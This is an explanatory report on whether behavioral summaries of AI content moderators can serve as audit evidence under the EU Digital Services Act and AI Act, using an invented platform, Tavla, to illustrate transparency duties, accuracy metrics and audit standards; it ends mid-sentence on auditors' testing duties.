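# Can behavioral summaries of AI moderators serve as audit evidence under platform regulation?

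## What is a behavioral summary of an AI moderator?

Content moderation means deciding what happens to users' posts, comments, images and videos on an online platform. A moderator may take a post down, leave it up, or restrict it more mildly, for example by showing it to fewer people. An AI moderator is an automated system that makes these decisions or recommends them to a person. A behavioral summary is a readable, general account of how such a system decides. A very short example is "It removes threats against named people and keeps insults aimed at politicians."

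The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online services such as marketplaces, app stores and social networks. It requires very large platforms to undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm. The European Commission designates platforms as very large once they reach about 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors have examined Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, AliExpress and Pornhub, among others (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox joined the list of designated services in August 2026, bringing it to 28, and have until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

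An auditor of one of the larger services cannot read its many millions of decisions one by one, so a short text that described them accurately would be very useful. How much the auditor should trust the text depends partly on the kind of system it describes and partly on whether someone wrote it before the decisions or inferred it from them afterwards.

### From post to decision

The older kind of AI moderator is a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Spotify staff, describes how platforms usually build one. Policy experts write guidelines, and human annotators follow them to label a large set of posts. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its output matches the labels as closely as possible.

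The classifier gives each new post a score, say between 0 and 1, and the platform's software compares the score with a cut-off that staff have chosen. If the cut-off is 0.8, the software removes a post that scores 0.83 and leaves up one that scores 0.78, or sends the latter to a human reviewer if the platform has set aside a range of doubtful scores for review. Lowering the cut-off catches more harassment but also removes more harmless posts.

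A classifier does not use a written rule when it classifies content. It is trained on labels that annotators assign under the platform's guidelines, and nobody can read a rule off the resulting weights. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a human rights study of automated moderation (Wisniak, 2025), traces many inconsistencies to this reliance on other people's labels. Annotators also disagree with one another, as Palla and colleagues point out. When a platform revises its guidelines, it often cannot afford to relabel its old data, so a classifier may have learned partly from a rule the platform has since dropped.

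The newer kind is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has learned from a great deal of text and can respond to instructions in ordinary language, so the platform can give it the rule directly. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt (a prompt is the text that a language model receives as input). For each post, software combines the written policy and the post into a single prompt. The model returns a category, sometimes with a reason, and the software takes the action the platform has assigned to that category. To change the rule, the platform's staff edit the text, without having to label new examples or retrain the model.

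*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) gives an example of such a policy for hate speech. Both had run safety teams, Willner at OpenAI and Chakrabarti at Meta. Under their policy, the model first checks whether the text counts as non-hateful and, if so, stops there. Otherwise, it considers three hateful categories and picks the most severe one that fits. The policy also defines key terms, such as "protected characteristic", and each category lists near misses that do not belong before the cases that do. The order matters because, in their experience, a model tends to sort a post into the first category that roughly fits.

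In January 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti still thought language models were too slow and too expensive for live moderation on a large platform. Platforms have since adopted them, though the two kinds of moderator are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Wisniak explained in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, that many platforms license a language model or take an open one and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. A fine-tuned model's behavior depends on both the prompt and those examples. Platforms will probably also keep using cheap classifiers to catch spam, with language models handling the harder posts.

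### How far platforms rely on AI moderators

Platforms must send the European Commission a record of each decision to restrict content. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* has a running counter for the latest 180 days, which has shown 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms, with 43% of the decisions marked as fully automated. These figures do not represent social media well, because two of the three most frequently reported types of violation, unsafe products and consumer information, concern online shops.

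*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% as partly automated, yet its own transparency report for the same months describes very high levels of full automation. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their owner, Meta, reports extensive automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation, which is hard to believe because most of them came within a day of the post. Some of these platforms clearly rely on automation for most of their moderation, but the filings are too inconsistent to rank the platforms by how much they automate.

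The filings also don't separate classifiers from language models. Writing in April 2025, Wisniak found hardly any public information on who used language models for moderation. Meta is the main exception. In 2025 it reported that language models had begun to outperform people in some policy areas, and that it used them to clear posts from the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule, according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand much more enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" and rely less on outside review firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that these systems are language-model tools.

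The best available number for how far moderation has shifted from humans to AI is second-hand. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company wanted them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

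Opinions differ on how well AI moderation is working. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with a drop in adult nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Employees told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they should leave alone. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figure is an average, which can improve while moderation in, say, Hungarian gets worse. To find out, an outsider would need to know which posts the systems remove, which is roughly what a behavioral summary is meant to describe.

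### A summary in five lines

Take an invented discussion platform, Tavla, with 60 million monthly users in the EU. Tavla bans harassment, and a language model enforces the ban. Its policy staff describe the moderator's behavior like this:

1. It removes posts that threaten a person with violence, or that wish death or serious illness on them.
2. It removes posts that insult a private individual whom the post names, tags or answers.
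3. It removes posts that reveal a private individual's home address, phone number or workplace without that person's consent.
4. It removes posts that urge other people to contact, report or confront a particular person.
5. It keeps posts that quote abuse in order to report or condemn it, and posts that criticize what a public figure has said or done.

The model receives the same five lines, rephrased as instructions, with every post. Suppose a user writes: "Marta works at the bakery on Mill Street until six. Go and tell her what you think of her." Lines 3 and 4 both apply, and anyone who has read the summary would expect the post to come down. Other posts are less clear. If a woman shares a threatening message she has received, with the sender's phone number still visible, her post falls under both line 3 and line 5, and the summary has no rule for which takes precedence.

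Tavla's five lines are a documented policy, which means the platform wrote them in advance to set out the rules it says the moderator applies. An extracted policy is written afterwards, by someone who collects the moderator's actual decisions and describes the pattern in them. If an analyst did this for Tavla and found that the moderator keeps quoted abuse only when the author condemns it in the first sentence, her version of line 5 would include that condition, and it would predict the next decision better than Tavla's own version does.

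A documented policy is wrong about the moderator whenever the model does not follow it, however carefully staff drafted it. An extracted policy can instead be wrong because the analyst never saw the relevant posts. If she collected no posts in Greek, for example, anything in her summary about how the moderator treats Greek posts is a guess.

How directly a documented policy affects decisions also depends on the kind of moderator. For a classifier, the document is typically the guidelines that annotators once worked from, whereas for a language model it can be the text of the prompt, which has a much more direct effect. But a prompt that works well may be hard for people to read, and Willner and Chakrabarti concede that policies in their style can become repetitive enough to cause this problem. A platform may then write a shorter version for outsiders, which someone has to check against the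 original.

### What a behavioral summary is not

Marta's neighbor, whose post Tavla removed, will receive a statement of reasons. The DSA requires this notice for each restriction, and the European Commission explains that it must give clear and specific grounds, with a reference to the law or the platform's terms. The statement covers only his post. He might learn from it that he revealed someone's workplace, but not whether Tavla would have removed the post without the street name. Collecting many statements would not produce a summary either, because the public database holds only data about each decision, not the posts themselves.

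Statistics cover many decisions, while a statement of reasons covers only one, but they don't describe the rule the system applies. In figures that Trujillo and colleagues gathered for the second half of 2025, Facebook reported that its automated moderation had a precision of 96% (the share of flagged posts that broke the rules) and a recall of 52% (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught). By Facebook's own count, the system missed nearly half of the violations, and nobody can tell from the two percentages whether these were veiled threats, posts in less widely spoken languages or something else.

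Public community guidelines tell users what they may post, whereas a behavioral summary describes what a particular system does with the posts. The guidelines are the easiest document to mistake for a behavioral summary because they too are general rules in plain language. They are also central to moderation. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025 platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not because someone had reported the content as illegal. But guidelines can stay the same when the system enforcing them changes. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta stresses that its Community Standards stay the same while new AI systems take over enforcement. A behavioral summary of the old system would need to be completely rechecked after such a change, because the new one may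 treat the same posts differently.

### Who would use it

Marta's neighbor could compare his post with the five lines of Tavla's summary and decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble. It often is. By the Commission's count, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the DSA took effect. Tavla's compliance staff, who have to show that the company meets its legal duties, would use the summary to describe the moderator in their yearly risk assessment and to notice when a new model or a reworded prompt has changed its behavior. The outside auditor would treat each line as a prediction and test it against a sample of decisions. The regulator, usually the Commission in the case of a very large platform, would use the summary to decide what else to request, perhaps every decision from the past month that depended on line 5. Researchers could use it to look for uneven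 treatment, for instance by checking whether line 2 applies to the same insult in Polish as in English. A roughly correct summary is good enough for a user, but an auditor who relies on one to sign an opinion needs to know how often it is wrong, and about which posts.

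## Which legal duties could a summary help to meet?

The DSA does not mention behavioral summaries, but several of its articles require platforms to describe, measure and explain their moderation. The articles differ in what platforms must provide and who receives it. Under Article 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), an auditor assesses compliance each year with the whole chapter that contains these duties. Because these duties differ, a summary can be good evidence on one and useless on another. Tavla's five lines may help considerably to show that its terms describe its moderation, but they cannot show how many posts its moderator removes by mistake.

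### What a platform must tell its users

Article 14 applies to online intermediaries of every size. Their terms and conditions must include information on the policies, procedures and tools they use to moderate content, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The terms must be public, machine-readable and written in clear, unambiguous language. A very large platform must publish them in the official languages of every EU country where it offers its service, so Tavla would need Greek and Finnish words for "insult" that cover the same content as the English word.

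Tavla's five lines, used as a documented policy, would meet much of this duty because they state in plain words what the moderator removes and keeps. Tavla would still have to explain when a person reviews a decision and how its complaint system works.

Article 14 may not require so much detail. A platform could argue that one sentence, such as "We use automated systems to detect harassment," already counts as information on its tools. It would also have a practical reason to say no more, since harassers can read the terms and line 5 might teach them to disguise a threat as a quotation. But users can hardly follow a rule if they cannot foresee how the platform applies it. The wording allows both readings. However, Article 42 lets platforms withhold sensitive information from published reports, and Article 14 has no such exception. This suggests that lawmakers did not expect the terms to contain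 anything sensitive, so a full behavioral summary probably goes beyond the legal minimum.

Clear terms can still misdescribe what the moderator does. If Tavla's moderator keeps quoted abuse only when the author condemns it in the first sentence, a user who relied on line 5 could lose a post that the terms allow. Article 14(4) requires a platform to apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for rights such as freedom of expression. A documented policy is not evidence that the platform does so, but an extracted policy can at least show where the moderator departs from the terms.

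Platforms must also tell users about significant changes to their terms. This duty does not obviously apply if Tavla switches to a model that handles quotations differently but leaves the wording of its terms unchanged. Very large platforms must give users a concise summary of the terms, including the available remedies. This is a shortened legal document, and a platform could write an excellent one that included very little about its AI moderator.

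Article 17 requires Tavla to give Marta's neighbor a statement of reasons explaining what it did to his post, which facts it relied on, and whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision. Tavla must also name the term he broke, explain why his post breaks it, and tell him how to appeal. The statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible.

The summary supplies only one item on that list, the rule. "You broke line 3" explains little unless Tavla adds that he gave Marta's workplace and the street it is on.

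An auditor can learn more from the summary by comparing it with many statements at once. If line 3 really causes the removal of posts that name a workplace, the statements for those posts should cite the privacy rule. If most of them cite spam instead, either the summary or the statements are wrong. This check works only for restrictions, because Tavla sends no statement of reasons when the moderator wrongly leaves a threat up. Someone who reported the threat does get a notice under Article 16, which must mention any use of automation but need not explain the rule.

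### What goes into a transparency report

Intermediaries other than the smallest firms must also publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms must do so every six months. If they use automated means, Article 15(1)(e) requires the report to include a qualitative description of those means, their precise purposes, indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, and any safeguards.

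Platforms used to report in their own formats, which made the reports hard to compare, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act now in effect* acknowledges. Since July 2025 they have had to collect data for two common templates, one for numbers and one for text. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains both, with instructions. The text template has four fields on automated moderation:

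- a description of the automated means, including the parameters the platform has set for them
- the precise purposes, for example which risks the automation addresses
- the accuracy indicators, with the inputs and the method behind them
- the safeguards that accompany the automation

Each field holds up to 5,000 characters. Tavla's five lines take up little more than 500 and would fit into the first field, but they cover only harassment. A platform with separate rules on fraud, nudity, terrorism and a dozen other subjects could give each only a few sentences. The lines also contain no parameters. For a classifier, the obvious one to report is the cut-off score. For a language model the choice is less clear, because the regulation does not define "parameter", and a platform might give the model's version, the full prompt or neither. The remaining fields require information that a list of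 rules does not contain, such as how often staff check the moderator's decisions.

The numbers template requires accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Suppose Tavla's moderator handles 10,000 posts, of which 200 are harassment. It removes 150 posts, and 120 of those are harassment. Its precision is 120 out of 150, or 80%, and its recall is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 98.9%, because it also left up 9,770 harmless posts. A moderator that removed nothing would have an accuracy of 98%. A reader can't work out any of these figures from the five lines, which would be the same if recall were 20%.

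People have to judge a sample of posts to produce such figures. The instructions ask for recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the violations that the moderator missed, which are still on the platform, so Tavla would have to sample posts it left up as well. The regulation lets each platform choose its method and requires only a description of it, so two platforms with the same recall figure may have measured different things.

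Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, but not search engines, to break the figures down by official EU language. A violation that appears only in an image is not counted under any language. Under a much weaker rule, platforms should, "where possible", describe how error rates vary between groups of people, such as demographic categories.

The templates have other gaps that an auditor would notice. Platforms count the measures they took solely by automated means and those they took without any automation. A removal that a model proposed and a person confirmed fits neither count, so a reader has to work out the number of such mixed cases by subtraction.

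The accuracy figures also aren't broken down by a platform's own rules. Tavla may add a row to count its removals for doxing (publishing someone's private details), which roughly matches line 3. But it reports accuracy by system and language, so nobody can tell from the report whether line 3 causes more mistakes than line 1. A behavioral summary with an error rate beside each line would be more informative than either template.

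The Implementing Regulation encourages but does not require platforms to attach a further document with their methodological choices, some context and an easily comprehensible summary. A full behavioral summary would fit there much better than in a 5,000-character field.

### A faithful summary of a biased moderator

A summary describes rules, but several of these duties concern errors or effects on people, so a longer or more careful summary would not solve the problem. Suppose that friends who speak one of the smaller languages on Tavla call each other "goat" as a joke, while in the platform's English posts the word is nearly always hostile. The moderator removes every post that calls a private individual a goat, in any language. An analyst notices the pattern and adds it to her extracted policy.

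An auditor then tests the new line on 1,000 posts in the smaller language. It predicts the moderator's decision every time, so its fidelity, the match between predicted and actual decisions, is 100%. Native speakers read the same posts and judge that 900 were jokes between friends, so the moderator's precision is 10% even though the summary's fidelity is 100%. In a second sample of 1,000 English posts, 50 are harmless. The same rule, applied to everyone, has removed harmless posts 18 times as often in the smaller language as in English.

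A perfectly faithful summary of a biased moderator is therefore not evidence that the platform complies with the law. If anything, it is evidence that the platform does not comply, since the auditor can use it to choose which posts to check. The auditor could not have used it to find the bias without the native speakers, because neither the summary nor the moderator's decisions showed that the jokes were harmless.

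A summary can also be badly wrong about a moderator that treats users well, perhaps because staff improved the prompt and forgot to update the summary. An auditor who found the mismatch would have reason to criticize the platform's documentation, but not yet its moderation.

One field in the text template comes closer to measuring effects on people. Platforms must give a measure of users' exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, such as its share of all views. This covers harm from content the moderator missed, but not the 900 jokes the moderator removed, because nobody saw them after that.

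### Finding risks and reducing them

Effects on people are central to the risk duties. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks from their services at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health, minors and people's well-being. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the framework covers the services with the widest reach because they can have the most impact on their users.

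A platform must consider how its moderation systems influence each risk, including regional and linguistic differences. It must also assess the risks before it introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on them. Replacing a classifier with a language model for all of a platform's harassment rules could well count as introducing such a function.

A behavioral summary is useful here because people can read it. Line 4 of Tavla's summary covers posts that urge others to contact a particular person, such as "Email the mayor before Thursday's vote on the tram line." Line 5 protects criticism of public figures, but this post criticizes nobody, so on a plain reading Tavla removes it. Anyone looking for risks to public debate could spot this in a minute, without seeing any moderation decisions. They might also notice that a fake nude image of a classmate, posted without comment, does not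 clearly fall under any of the five lines. Unless another Tavla policy covers such an image, the platform has a gap on gender-based violence.

Article 34 also requires the platform to consider how severe and how probable a risk is. The summary does not show whether Tavla removes three civic appeals a year or 4,000 a month, whether they come mostly from one country, or whether people have stopped posting them. To find out, Tavla needs counts, samples and probably conversations with the affected users.

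If Tavla uses a summary in its assessment, it must keep that summary, because platforms have to preserve supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. An official could then compare the 2026 and 2027 versions and ask why a line had changed.

Once a platform has identified a risk, Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. These can include changing the terms, adapting moderation processes, and testing and adapting algorithmic systems. Tavla might amend line 4 to exclude calls to contact public officials about their work. The old and new documented policies would show what Tavla changed on paper, and policies extracted before and after the amendment could confirm that the moderator now behaves differently.

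To show that the measure was effective, Tavla would separately need to find that wrongful removals of civic appeals had fallen, say from 4,000 a month to 300, and that officials were not receiving more abuse as a result. The article requires particular attention to the effects of such measures on fundamental rights, so a change that protected one group's speech but exposed another group to threats would need a justification.

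### Explaining the moderator to a regulator

A behavioral summary most closely fits the duty in Article 40(3), which requires a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems at the request of the Commission or the Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator is the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base.

An extracted policy describes the system's functioning, and when a language model receives the documented policy in its prompt, that policy is a large part of the logic. To explain the design, Tavla would also have to set out why it chose this model, what examples it fine-tuned the model on and which doubtful posts go to a human reviewer. To explain the testing, it would need to describe the test posts, the results and the failures its staff found.

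This explanation can be long and complex because its readers are specialists who can ask follow-up questions. Article 40(1) also gives them access to the data they need to assess compliance, so they can check the summary against the moderator's actual decisions. (Researchers have separate, narrower access to data.) A summary that is too thin for an audit opinion can still be a reasonable starting point for the specialists' questions.

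Article 42 determines how much of this reaches the public. A very large platform sends its risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit report to the regulators, and must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information and details that would harm users or seriously weaken its security from the published version, but it must give the regulators the full version and the reasons for each removal. A summary inside a risk assessment could therefore exist in two versions, and the public one might lack the exceptions in line 5, which a user most needs in order to know what she may post.

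The published version may also be out of date. If Tavla finishes its assessment in January and receives the audit report a year later, it has until April to publish. By then the summary will be fifteen months old, and Tavla may have changed the model, the prompt or both.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties, including stricter documentation, on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems*, a guide to the law, names the eight areas they fall under: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Content moderation is not among them, so a language model that is high-risk when it ranks job applicants is not high-risk when it decides which posts stay up on Tavla.

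A few AI moderators might fall under Annex III because of how they work. For example, a tool that reads emotions from faces in live video could count as emotion recognition, which Annex III lists under biometrics. The classification depends largely on the intended purpose that the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*.

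Annex III of the AI Act does not apply to an ordinary text moderator, so nobody has to draw up technical documentation for it under Article 11, declare its accuracy under Article 15, or explain its individual decisions under Article 86. A platform's auditor therefore cannot ask for an AI Act file on the moderator and check the summary against it.

Article 11 still shows what documentation lawmakers considered adequate for systems that can seriously affect people. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the provider must complete this documentation before the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the system's general logic and main design choices, the data behind it, the arrangements for human oversight, and the test procedures, with dated and signed reports. The provider must also state the system's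 accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used, and any foreseeable risks of discrimination.

A behavioral summary would cover part of the general logic that Annex IV asks for and little else. Annex IV also requires accuracy by group, which the DSA templates request only "where possible". Tavla could follow the annex voluntarily, and its auditor would learn far more from the resulting documentation than from a five-line summary.

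Even for high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Both new dates appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

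The duties on general-purpose models already apply and were not part of the delay, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. A general-purpose model, such as the language model that Tavla has licensed for moderation, can serve many tasks. Under Article 53 and Annex XII, the model's provider must give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do. The documentation covers the tasks the model suits, its acceptable use policy, its inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model belongs to the most capable class. This exemption matters because some platforms build their moderators on open models.

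Such documentation describes the model before Tavla has given it any rules, so it doesn't cover how the moderator treats quoted abuse. If Tavla fine-tunes the model heavily enough to become a provider itself, recital 109 of the AI Act limits its duties to the modification, for instance to information on the new training data. An auditor could learn from that information that Tavla trained the model on 50,000 harassment cases, but not how the model now handles new ones.

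The AI Act and the DSA also overlap. Recital 118 of the AI Act concerns AI systems and models built into very large platforms and search engines. Because these services already have to manage their risks under the DSA, the corresponding duties of the AI Act count as fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A recital helps to interpret a law but is not binding. The word "corresponding" also seems to limit this recital to risk management, so the documentation for business customers would still be required. For a platform's AI moderator, the assessment of harm to users therefore mostly falls under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA.

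ChatGPT is a prominent case of this overlap because it runs on a general-purpose model and the DSA now regulates it at its strictest level. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people use its search function, more than three times the threshold. *Recital 119* of the AI Act (European Commission) had already given online search engines as an example of an intermediary service that an AI system may provide.

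OpenAI must finish its first risk assessment by the time the duties take effect in January 2027. Unlike Tavla's, a behavioral summary of ChatGPT's search function would probably have to describe which sources the system leaves out of its answers and which questions it declines, rather than which users' posts it removes. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission's supervision is under way.

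### Duties and verdicts

The table assumes that the summary is accurate. If it is not, even the favorable verdicts fail.

| Duty | What the law requires | Who receives it | Would a summary meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 14(1) | Information in the terms on moderation rules and tools | Users | Largely, once the platform adds human review and complaints |
| DSA, Article 14(4) | Diligent, objective and proportionate enforcement | No one; it is a duty of conduct | Helps to find departures from the rules, but cannot show compliance |
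| DSA, Article 15(1)(e), description | Account of the automated means, with purposes and safeguards | The public | Covers most of the description, but not parameters, purposes or safeguards |
| DSA, Article 15(1)(e), accuracy | Accuracy indicators and possible error rate | The public | Misses the point |
| DSA, Article 17 | Reasons for one restriction | The affected user | Helps by supplying the rule, but not the facts |
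| DSA, Article 34 | Assessment of systemic risks | Regulators, later the public | Helps to find risks, but not to measure them |
| DSA, Article 35 | Effective measures against those risks | Regulators, later the public | Helps to show that a rule changed, but not that the change worked |
| DSA, Article 40(3) | Explanation of design, logic, functioning and testing | Regulators, on request | Helps with logic and functioning |
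| DSA, Article 42(2)(c) | Accuracy for each official EU language | The public | Misses the point |
| DSA, Article 42(4) | Publication of risk, mitigation and audit reports | Regulators and the public | Helps only as part of the risk assessment |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | Authorities | Not required for ordinary moderation; would cover only part of the general logic |
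| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Documentation of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on the model | Misses the point, because the duty concerns the model before anyone adds moderation rules |

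## What does the DSA accept as audit evidence?

The DSA lets an auditor use almost any document as evidence, so Tavla's five lines qualify. But how much they can prove depends mostly on who wrote them and what that person uses them for. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which supplements Article 37 of the DSA, contains the detailed rules.

### How the yearly audit works

Tavla chooses its own auditor and, under the rules of the European Parliament and Council, pays for the audit. The auditor must be independent. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a commentary on the regulation, the auditor may not sell Tavla other services in the year before or after the audit, audit Tavla for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result. Under Recital 8 of the regulation, even a one-off test of a platform's moderation systems counts as one of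 these services. If Tavla pays a consulting firm in March to extract a policy from its moderator's decisions for internal use, it cannot hire that firm as its auditor in the autumn.

Before the audit starts, Tavla must send the auditor a description of its internal controls, the measurements it has taken with them, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms. The auditor can also demand access to data, staff and systems. It then analyzes the risks, writes down its methods and gathers evidence. For each duty it reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion with enough confidence must explain why in a disclaimer of opinion.

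Each audit covers the whole period since the last one. For a newly designated service, the period starts four months after the Commission's notice, and the report is due within a year of that start. The first audit report on ChatGPT's search function should therefore be ready by about January 2028. Some platforms asked for an audit at a single point in time, according to the memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023, as adopted). The Commission kept the longer period. If Tavla replaced its model in June, a summary written in September describes only part of the audited year, and the auditor needs the earlier version as well.

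### Easy to admit, hard to rely on

Article 2(6) of the regulation defines audit evidence as "any information" that an auditor uses to support its findings, conclusions and opinion. Possible sources include documents, databases, interviews and tests. Tavla's summary is therefore admissible, but a screenshot or an engineer's passing remark in an interview would be too, so admissibility does little to show that the summary is good evidence.

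Article 11 demands much more. The evidence must be relevant, sufficient to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion, and reliable in the auditor's professional judgment. Tavla's five lines are relevant to only some duties. One document is enough to show that Tavla has a written rule against publishing home addresses, but no document, however long, is enough to show that the moderator follows this rule in Greek and Finnish. Recital 31 applies the same standard of reliability to evidence from the platform and evidence from elsewhere.

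Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Checkbox*, a study of early DSA audits, that the law sets no specific threshold for sufficient evidence and that auditors can interpret the same duty very differently. They also acknowledge that a rigid standard might not suit platforms that differ so much. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about how much testing Tavla's summary needs.

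### Errors, thresholds and risks

Much of the regulation's vocabulary comes from financial auditing. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for that profession. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers checks of anything other than past financial accounts. Solarova and colleagues report that auditors used this standard for the first round of DSA audits.

A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error, intentional or not, in what the platform gives its auditor. Suppose again that Tavla's moderator keeps quoted abuse only when the author condemns it in the first sentence. Line 5 doesn't mention this condition. If Tavla presents line 5 as a description of what the moderator does, the omission is a misstatement, even if nobody at Tavla knows about it. If Tavla presents the line only as the rule it has given the model, the line may be accurate.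 An auditor should therefore get Tavla to state in writing which it means.

The definition also covers test environments. If Tavla lets the auditor experiment on a copy of the moderator that still has last year's prompt, the copy contains a misstatement. An error in a policy that the auditor has extracted is the auditor's mistake rather than a misstatement, because Tavla did not supply the policy.

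The materiality threshold is the point beyond which errors, alone or together, would reasonably affect the auditor's conclusions. The auditor must set it before starting work and publish it in the report, as a number or in words. Say Tavla's moderator makes 100,000 harassment decisions a month, 2,000 of them about quoted abuse, and line 5 is wrong about half of those. Those 1,000 wrong predictions are 1% of the total, well below a threshold of 5%. But the people who lose these posts are mostly reporting abuse they have received, so an auditor could reasonably treat any undisclosed limit on line 5 as material, whatever the percentage. The IAASB lists the number of people affected and the effect on legal compliance among the factors to consider. It also warns that small errors add up. If each of the five lines were wrong about a different 1.2% of decisions, the total would be 6%, which is above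 the 5% threshold.

The auditor has to reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. Under ISAE 3000, a firm with reasonable assurance can write that, in its opinion, Tavla has complied. With "limited assurance", which the DSA does not allow, it could write only that nothing had come to its attention to suggest otherwise. Everyone the Commission consulted supported requiring reasonable assurance, although some auditors and platforms warned that the first audits would struggle to meet it. A summary that correctly predicts 97% of decisions does not give an auditor 97% assurance, because reasonable assurance isn't a percentage.

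Audit risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion. The regulation divides it into three components:

- Inherent risk comes with the service and the duty. Tavla hosts arguments among strangers in many languages, and a duty to moderate proportionately is easier to breach than a duty to publish a report on time.
- Control risk is the risk that the platform's own checks fail to prevent or correct a misstatement in time. It is high if nobody at Tavla rechecks the summary when an engineer rewords the prompt.
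- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement that matters, for instance because its sample contains no Greek posts.

The IAASB defines inherent risk slightly differently, as how prone the information is to serious error before anyone checks it. This definition allows a rough calculation. If there is a 40% chance that the summary starts out seriously wrong, Tavla's checks miss half of such errors, and the auditor misses a tenth of those that remain, the chance that a serious error survives is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. If the auditor only reads the summary and misses eight errors in ten, the chance rises to 16%. These numbers are invented, and the IAASB treats such risks as a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement. Still, the auditor can directly lower only the last of the three factors, by testing more.

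### When the auditor must test the moderator

The regulation distinguishes tests from "substantive analytical procedures". A test is a measurement, experiment or other check, such as sending the moderator 500 posts and recording what it does. In an analytical procedure, the auditor assesses information to infer whether the platform complies, for example by comparing the moderator's prompt with the platform's terms or studying the moderator's logs.

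Under Article 10(5), the auditor must always analyze and test the platform's internal controls, and analyze compliance with each duty, including the algorithms involved. It is required to test compliance itself, and therefore the moderator, only if it has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary to reach its conclusion.

An auditor could therefore, in theory, approve Tavla's enforcement of its terms without sending the moderator a single post. The DSA Observatory describes tests of algorithms as "not in principle mandatory", though it expects most audits to include them. Recital 27 mentions tests "in certain cases", whereas under recital 30 the methods for auditing algorithmic systems should include them. The examples in recital 30 are independently reproducing a platform's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, and adversarial testing, in which the auditor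 tries to make the system fail.

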